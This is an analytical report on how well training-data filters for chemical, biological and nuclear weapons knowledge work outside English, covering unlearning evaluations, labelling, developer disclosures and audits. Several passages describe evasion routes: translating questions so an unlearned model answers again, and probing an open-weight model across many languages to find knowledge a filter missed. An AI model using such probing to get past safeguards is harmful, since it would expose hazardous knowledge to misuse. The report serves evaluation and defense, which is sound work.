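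| Cybersecurity, Farsi | After unlearning | 17.8% | 46.8% | 38% |

The score rose from 3.0% in English to 37.4% in Hindi mainly because translation got the model to answer, so the rise does not show that most of the lost knowledge was still available in Hindi. The English score was far below the 25% that guessing would give because the model mostly failed to choose an option. When it did choose one, it was usually right.

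Doshi and Stickland don't give the original model's score in Hindi, so readers can't tell how much of its Hindi knowledge survived. They also report only the most effective rewording for each model. Translation worked best for the two LLMU results in the table, but other rewordings or added examples worked better on the other models whose performance they restored. When they used RMU on the same Llama model, no rewording restored useful performance on WMDP.

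Anyone testing a filter should therefore report how many questions the model answered as well as how many it got right. The developer should also test the model before training it to refuse, and without a guard model. If the model refused a question in English but answered it in Hindi, the difference would look like a gap in the filter's coverage. Scoring the probability of each possible answer, as O'Brien and colleagues did in one version of their exam, avoids unanswered questions.

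Translating the exam can also make some questions easier to guess. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. Answers change length in translation, so a question that was hard to guess in English may be easy to guess in Turkish. The developer would have to repeat the screening in each language.

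A translated exam covers only what its English-speaking writers thought to ask. The Forum notes that some technical knowledge is available mainly in other languages, and a filter could let that knowledge through without affecting the score. Writing new questions in each language would solve this but be expensive. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) puts the cost of its 4,157 expert-written questions at more than $200,000, or about $48 each. At that price, writing 1,273 new biology questions in each of 20 languages would cost about $1.2 million, assuming the experts could be found.

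### Who can label the documents?

All of these methods except planting and the end-to-end test need someone to decide which documents are hazardous. The Forum says that each language requires people with native fluency and deep knowledge of the subject, and that such people are scarce. Export-control laws may also restrict who can see the material, and each additional translator or labelling platform increases the risk of a leak.

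Fluent readers are hard to find even when they don't need technical knowledge. When Zhang and colleagues checked their automatic grader against human judgments, they had native speakers for Chinese, Thai and Bengali but relied on Google Translate for the other languages, which included Swahili and Javanese. Their readers only had to judge whether a chatbot's reply was safe, which is much easier than judging a technical document.

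When hazardous documents are rare, even a low rate of false labels can make measured recall far too low. Suppose a reader goes through the 290,000 Thai documents, correctly marks all 29 hazardous ones, and wrongly marks one in 1,000 of the rest, or about 290. A perfect filter would catch the 29 and none of the 290, so its measured recall would be 29 / 319, or 9%. A second, more expert reader should therefore check every document the first one marks, which is manageable because there are only about 319.

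The two readers can have different skills. A Thai speaker with a general science education could pick out documents about pathogens or toxic chemicals, and a weapons specialist could then read translations of them. Some of the documents the first reader rejects should also be translated, so that the specialist can check for any that were missed. Measuring recall on proxy documents, such as virology texts, is easier still, because a Yoruba-speaking biology lecturer can recognize them without any background in weapons or access to secret material. The resulting figure covers only proxy documents, as does the 98% recall that O'Brien and colleagues report for English.

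A model judge could do the first reading, but someone has to check it in each language. The Forum describes tests led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, which used more than 6,000 prompts in ten languages. Automatic judges disagreed substantially with human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. Japanese has an enormous amount of digital text, so a developer can't assume a judge is reliable in a language just because that language has plenty of text.

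With so few qualified readers, developers will have to choose where to use them. The Forum suggests tiers, with full testing in priority languages, basic testing in others and a minimum standard for low-resource ones. For a training-data filter, the amount of text in each language is a sensible basis for the tiers. Russian and Chinese would justify native documents, a second filter and expert readers, while planted translations may be all that is practical in Yoruba. The Forum also sees national AI safety institutes as natural partners, because they can bring together native-speaking experts and provide secure facilities. Kenya took part in the Singapore tests, which makes a partnership conceivable for Swahili, but most low-resource languages have no such institute.

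## What do developers report about their filters' performance by language?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all report that they filter their training data, but their descriptions of that data don't seem to include figures for recall or false positives by language. Anthropic gives the fullest account of a hazard filter, though it describes an experiment rather than a released model. The developers of two openly documented multilingual models explain how they treated each language, but their filters targeted toxicity and poor quality, so that evidence is indirect.

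### Anthropic's filtering experiment

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons from pretraining data. They refer to six detection methods but list only five by number, two of which have two versions. They don't say which languages their documents were in, so the last column of the table is inference.

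| Method | How it scores a document | Likely weak point in another language |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | A small language model, trained on labelled harmful and harmless text, gives a score | Languages missing from the labelled text |
| Prompted classifier | Claude 3.5 Sonnet checks the document against a written description of harmful content | Languages that Claude reads poorly |
| Holdout loss | Two models try to predict the document, one of them specialized in harmful text | A specialist that knows only English hazardous text |
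| fastText | A simple classifier weighs single words and pairs of neighbouring words | Words that never occurred in the labelled text |
| Named entities | A program measures how densely listed names occur | Names with a different spelling |

Holdout loss relies on perplexity, the measure of how badly a model predicts a text. Suppose that an ordinary model has a perplexity of 20 on an English page, which is roughly like choosing among 20 equally likely next tokens, and the specialist has a perplexity of 8. The specialist predicts the page much better, so the filter flags it. If the specialist was trained only on English hazardous text, both models might have a perplexity of 30 on a Thai page about the same subject, and the filter would let the page through. (These numbers are invented.)

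The filtering methods that depend most on spelling also take the least compute. String matching needs the least, and fastText needs orders of magnitude less than the small language model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus. A developer who chooses a filter to save compute or money is therefore likely to get one that transfers badly to other languages.

The team had no labelled documents for testing the methods, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some. It produced the harmless documents by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a general exam for language models. A "helpful-only" version, which doesn't refuse requests, produced the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP. On these documents, the prompted classifier reached an F1 of 0.96 out of 1, and the fine-tuned one reached 0.94. With an F1 of 0.94, recall could be anywhere from about 89%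 to 100%, depending on how many false alarms the classifier raised.

Chen and colleagues also read samples of the real documents the filter flagged and found that these contained the kind of information the researchers wanted to remove. This helps check for false alarms, but it can't show what the filter missed.

The team chose the fine-tuned classifier to scan the corpus because it cost less. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data, with the same number of documents in each. At a threshold of 0.939, accuracy on WMDP was 33.7% for the unfiltered model and 30.8% for the filtered one. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points above chance, or 33%. Each score has a margin of 0.4 points, and shifting the two scores in opposite directions by that much gives a reduction of 25% to 41%. Scores on science, general knowledge, mathematics,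 prose and code didn't drop significantly.

The team also tried adding the prompted classifier as a second step, because it had done best on the synthetic documents. Accuracy on the proxy questions then rose slightly instead of falling. Chen and colleagues suggest that real documents differed too much from the synthetic ones, and that labelled examples may convey what counts as harmful better than a written prompt does. The original ranking may also have been due to chance, because the scores of 0.96 and 0.94 are close. Adding the list of names as a parallel check did not consistently improve results either.

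The synthetic documents were presumably in English, like the questions behind them, yet the filter that seemed best on exam answers was useless on web pages. Tests in other languages could mislead in the same way, since a filter that scores well on machine-written Russian could do badly on real Russian pages.

The 33% reduction is weak evidence of how well the filter works in other languages, because WMDP is in English. In the experiments on invented facts, models that had learned a fact in Russian or Chinese rarely gave it when both the question and the answer were in English. A filter that missed every Russian document might therefore have produced almost the same 30.8%.

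A first test by language would have taken little work. The team could have had the helpful-only model answer the same questions in Russian or Hindi, then calculated recall and false positives for each language. A very bad score would have been worth knowing about, though a good one would have proved little given what happened in English. Chen and colleagues don't report whether Anthropic used the filter for any released version of Claude.

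### Two multilingual models

The Apertus developers disclose much more about how they treated each language. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe training data in 1,811 languages, about 40% of it not in English. They filtered toxic text in nine languages: English, Chinese, French, German, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Spanish and Portuguese. For each one, they trained a small network on XLM-RoBERTa vectors, using equal numbers of toxic and harmless examples, and deleted the 5% of documents with the highest scores.

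The labels covered prejudice about origin, gender, religion and disability, along with violence and abuse. A calmly written chemistry manual would probably score low on all of these, so this is not a hazard filter. The other filters the team describe deal with personal information, quality and website owners' objections to AI training. It is therefore unsurprising that Altemir Mariñas and colleagues found the names of chemical weapons in this data, in English and in other languages.

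In the first 5 trillion tokens of the larger model's training, the German and Polish web text had been through a toxicity classifier, but the English had not. The English web text came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages that the team considered filtered enough already.

Coverage was also uneven among the large languages. The team filtered for quality in 20 languages besides English but had toxicity classifiers for only eight of them. Russian was not one of the eight, even though FineWeb2, which supplied most of the multilingual text, contains an enormous amount of Russian. The team left text in languages beyond the 20 as it was, because the amount available drops off so quickly. That decision is easier to defend than the omission of Russian, because in a low-resource language each harmless page deleted is a larger loss and there is less harmful text to catch.

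Hernández-Cano and colleagues show the distribution of toxicity scores in each of the nine languages, but their description of the filter includes no recall or false-positive rates. However, they released the trained classifiers and data-preparation scripts, so a Polish speaker with a labelled test set could measure both rates without the developers' help.

Nakamura, Mishra and colleagues (2024), who built an older model called Aurora-M, did not use two of their filters in every language, because one was too slow and the other removed too much. In *Aurora-M*, they describe training an existing model further on English, Finnish, Hindi, Japanese, Vietnamese and code. One filter sorted web pages by type of text, so that they could keep more of the rare types, such as poetry. They applied it only to English because their multilingual classifiers were prohibitively slow. The other filter kept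 pages that resembled those linked from Wikipedia. They trained similar classifiers for the other languages but exempted Finnish, because the filter left too little Finnish text.

Neither filter targeted weapons or even toxic text. To remove toxic and low-quality pages, the team used simple measures such as length and the share of very common words, which can't detect a well-written hazardous document. Speed should also be less of an obstacle now, since a small network on top of an encoder can score thousands of pages a minute.

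The developers noticed the problem with Finnish only when most of the Finnish text disappeared. They would notice a hazard filter that wrongly deleted most of a language for the same reason. But if a hazard filter catches nothing in Finnish, the amount of Finnish text doesn't change, so nobody would notice without a test. If a developer responds to false alarms by switching off a hazard filter for one language, all the hazardous text in that language stays in the data.

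### What model and system cards contain

Developers usually publish a model card or system card with each release, describing how they built and tested the model. OpenAI has made the most specific statement about hazard filtering in a released model. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that the company reused the CBRN filters from GPT-4o to filter the pretraining data of these two open-weight models for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge".

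Reusing a filter saves work, but any language gap in it carries over to the next model unless somebody fixes it. GPT-4o came out more than a year before gpt-oss, so a filter that was weak in Korean in 2024 could still have been weak in 2025. OpenAI also cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). This doesn't require a filter to recognize individual documents, so it works equally well in every language the datasets contain, but it removes harmless biology at the same rate as hazardous biology.

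OpenAI's statements about GPT-6 Astra, its newer flagship, are more general. The training data section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the data went through a processing pipeline, partly to reduce personal information. The *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions "safety filtering" but doesn't name weapons.

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* uses the same phrase, "safety filtering". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for how the training data was processed. In *Scaling how we build test advanced AI*, Meta lists filtering among the protections of its Muse Spark model and says it partly explains the model's tendency to refuse requests about biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic writes on its Transparency Hub that it used several methods to clean and filter the data for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

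The table summarizes what these developers write about training data. Where an entry is "Not found", the developer may still have done the filtering or measurement, or published the result elsewhere.

| Model | Filtering mentioned | Weapons named as a target | Languages the filter covers | Recall or false positives by language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | CBRN filters from GPT-4o | Yes | Not found | Not found |
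| GPT-6 Astra | Quality and safety filtering | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Cleaning and filtering | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Safety filtering | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Muse Spark | Filtering of training data | Indirectly, through refusals | Not found | Not found |

Statements this general can be true of very different filters. Suppose one developer's filter catches 95% of hazardous Russian documents and another's catches 20% (invented numbers). Both developers could truthfully write that they filter for safety, but the second developer's model would train on 16 times as much of that text, because its filter misses 80% rather than 5%.

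Developers publish much more about how their finished models behave than about their filters, but those results don't measure a filter's recall. OpenAI reports how often GPT-6 Astra refuses adversarial requests about biological risks, but a model can refuse all of those requests even if it has learned everything in its training data. Meta's explanation of Muse Spark's refusals has the same problem, because refusal training and other safeguards also contributed to them, so the result doesn't show how much the filter contributed.

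Refusals can also improve in languages the developers didn't target. Nakamura and colleagues trained Aurora-M on 5,000 examples of safe replies, some of them about CBRN risks. The examples were mostly in English, but the model's answers also became safer in other languages, including German, which the team hadn't focused on. This training didn't change the pretraining data, so the model could still have retained anything hazardous it had learned from German text. Many developers also publish scores for general ability by language, which help show where a weak filter would matter most.

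### What the EU form asks for

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content on a standard form. The form has separate fields for the data's "linguistic characteristics" and for a general description of the measures taken to remove illegal content, but none for a filter's results in each language.

OpenAI describes Astra's data as multilingual, with strong English coverage and substantial representation of the EU's official languages. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists English, Chinese, French and Spanish, along with Basque, Breton and Korean as languages with less text. The poor results for Basque with one encoder suggest that filters most need separate testing in languages like Basque and Breton. Both companies report more than 10 trillion tokens of text, the top category on the form,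 but neither gives the amount for any individual language. Readers therefore can't estimate how much hazardous Korean text a weak filter would let through.

The question about illegal content also doesn't cover everything a hazard filter may be meant to remove, such as a published virology paper, which is legal. OpenAI writes that its measures "may include" keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of each file with those of known illegal files. Hash-matching works on exact copies in any language, but a translation of a known document has a different fingerprint, so hash-matching would miss it. In its answer, Anthropic mentions "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking".

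The form ends with an optional field for other information about data processing, where a developer could report its filters' results by language. OpenAI and Anthropic both marked it as not applicable. Each summary covers a whole model or family of models, so one more line of detail would apply to every model covered. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), for example, covers the entire Gemini 3 Pro family.

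Official tests have so far focused more on language in chat models than in filters. The joint tests led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, for example, covered how finished models reply to prompts, but not what their training data contained.

### Why developers disclose so little

The simplest explanation is that many of these figures don't exist. Chen and colleagues had to generate test documents because they had no labelled ones, and O'Brien and colleagues didn't measure recall on real training data even in English. A developer that has never tested its filter in Hindi has no Hindi results to publish, though it could disclose that it hasn't tested.

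Other developers may have figures that they keep private. Stella Biderman, who heads EleutherAI and co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025) that companies avoid revealing details of pretraining because of competition and copyright concerns. "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it," she said of filtering. Biderman is an outsider to these companies, and they might give a different explanation.

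Competition and copyright give developers little reason to withhold a filter's recall, though they are reasons to keep the training data private. If a developer published that its filter catches 95% of hazardous documents in English and 60% in Korean, nobody could work out from those numbers which books or websites were in the training data. Astroware AI, which also sells in a competitive market, has published misses and false alarms by language group for its HaloGuard models.

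Security is a better reason for caution. An attacker could use a table of the languages where the filter is weak to work out where to look for knowledge it had missed. With an open-weight model, the developer couldn't correct the problem after publication.

But an attacker doesn't need the table, because putting 75 questions to a model in each of 50 languages takes only 3,750 prompts, which a program can send automatically. With an open-weight model, nobody would notice. Keeping the table secret protects a closed model somewhat better, since its developer can watch for such probing and block the account. But it also prevents people who could help, such as Korean researchers or a company deciding whether to use the model in Korea, from finding the weakness.

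The harm disclosure could do depends on what the developer discloses. A list of the terms and documents that a filter missed would be dangerous because it would point readers to the hazardous material. Recall by language is much less sensitive, and a developer could make it even less so by publishing only broad bands, such as above 90%, 50% to 90%, and below 50%. The most useful band might be "not tested", because readers currently can't tell an untested language from one whose results are secret.

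Developers could disclose the sensitive details confidentially. Weaponized Words, the collection of slurs that Altemir Mariñas and colleagues searched for, is a modest precedent because its owners give access only to research teams that request it. An auditor of a hazard filter would need to see the amount of text in each language, the thresholds, the test documents and the raw counts behind each recall figure. The auditor could also add their own documents to the raw text and run the developer's pipeline on them.

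Unlike publication alone, such an audit would address the risk that developers who design their own tests choose easy ones, perhaps without meaning to, as Anthropic's experience with synthetic documents suggests. An auditor could compare developers' filters fairly by testing them all on the same Russian and Hindi documents, and could keep the documents secret so that nobody could tune a filter to them.

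Access to the data itself would also help. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues built their index of the Apertus data with less than 0.1% of the computing used to train the models, so a large developer could easily build one for its auditors. Making every such index public would be riskier, because an index that helps auditors find hazardous documents a filter missed would equally help people who want to read them.

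A confidential audit would require the public to trust an auditor whose evidence it can't see, and that trust would be harder to justify if the developer had chosen and paid the auditor. The auditor would also face the same shortage of people who can both read Yoruba and recognize a hazardous document, but it could share those people among several developers so that each company wouldn't have to recruit its own.
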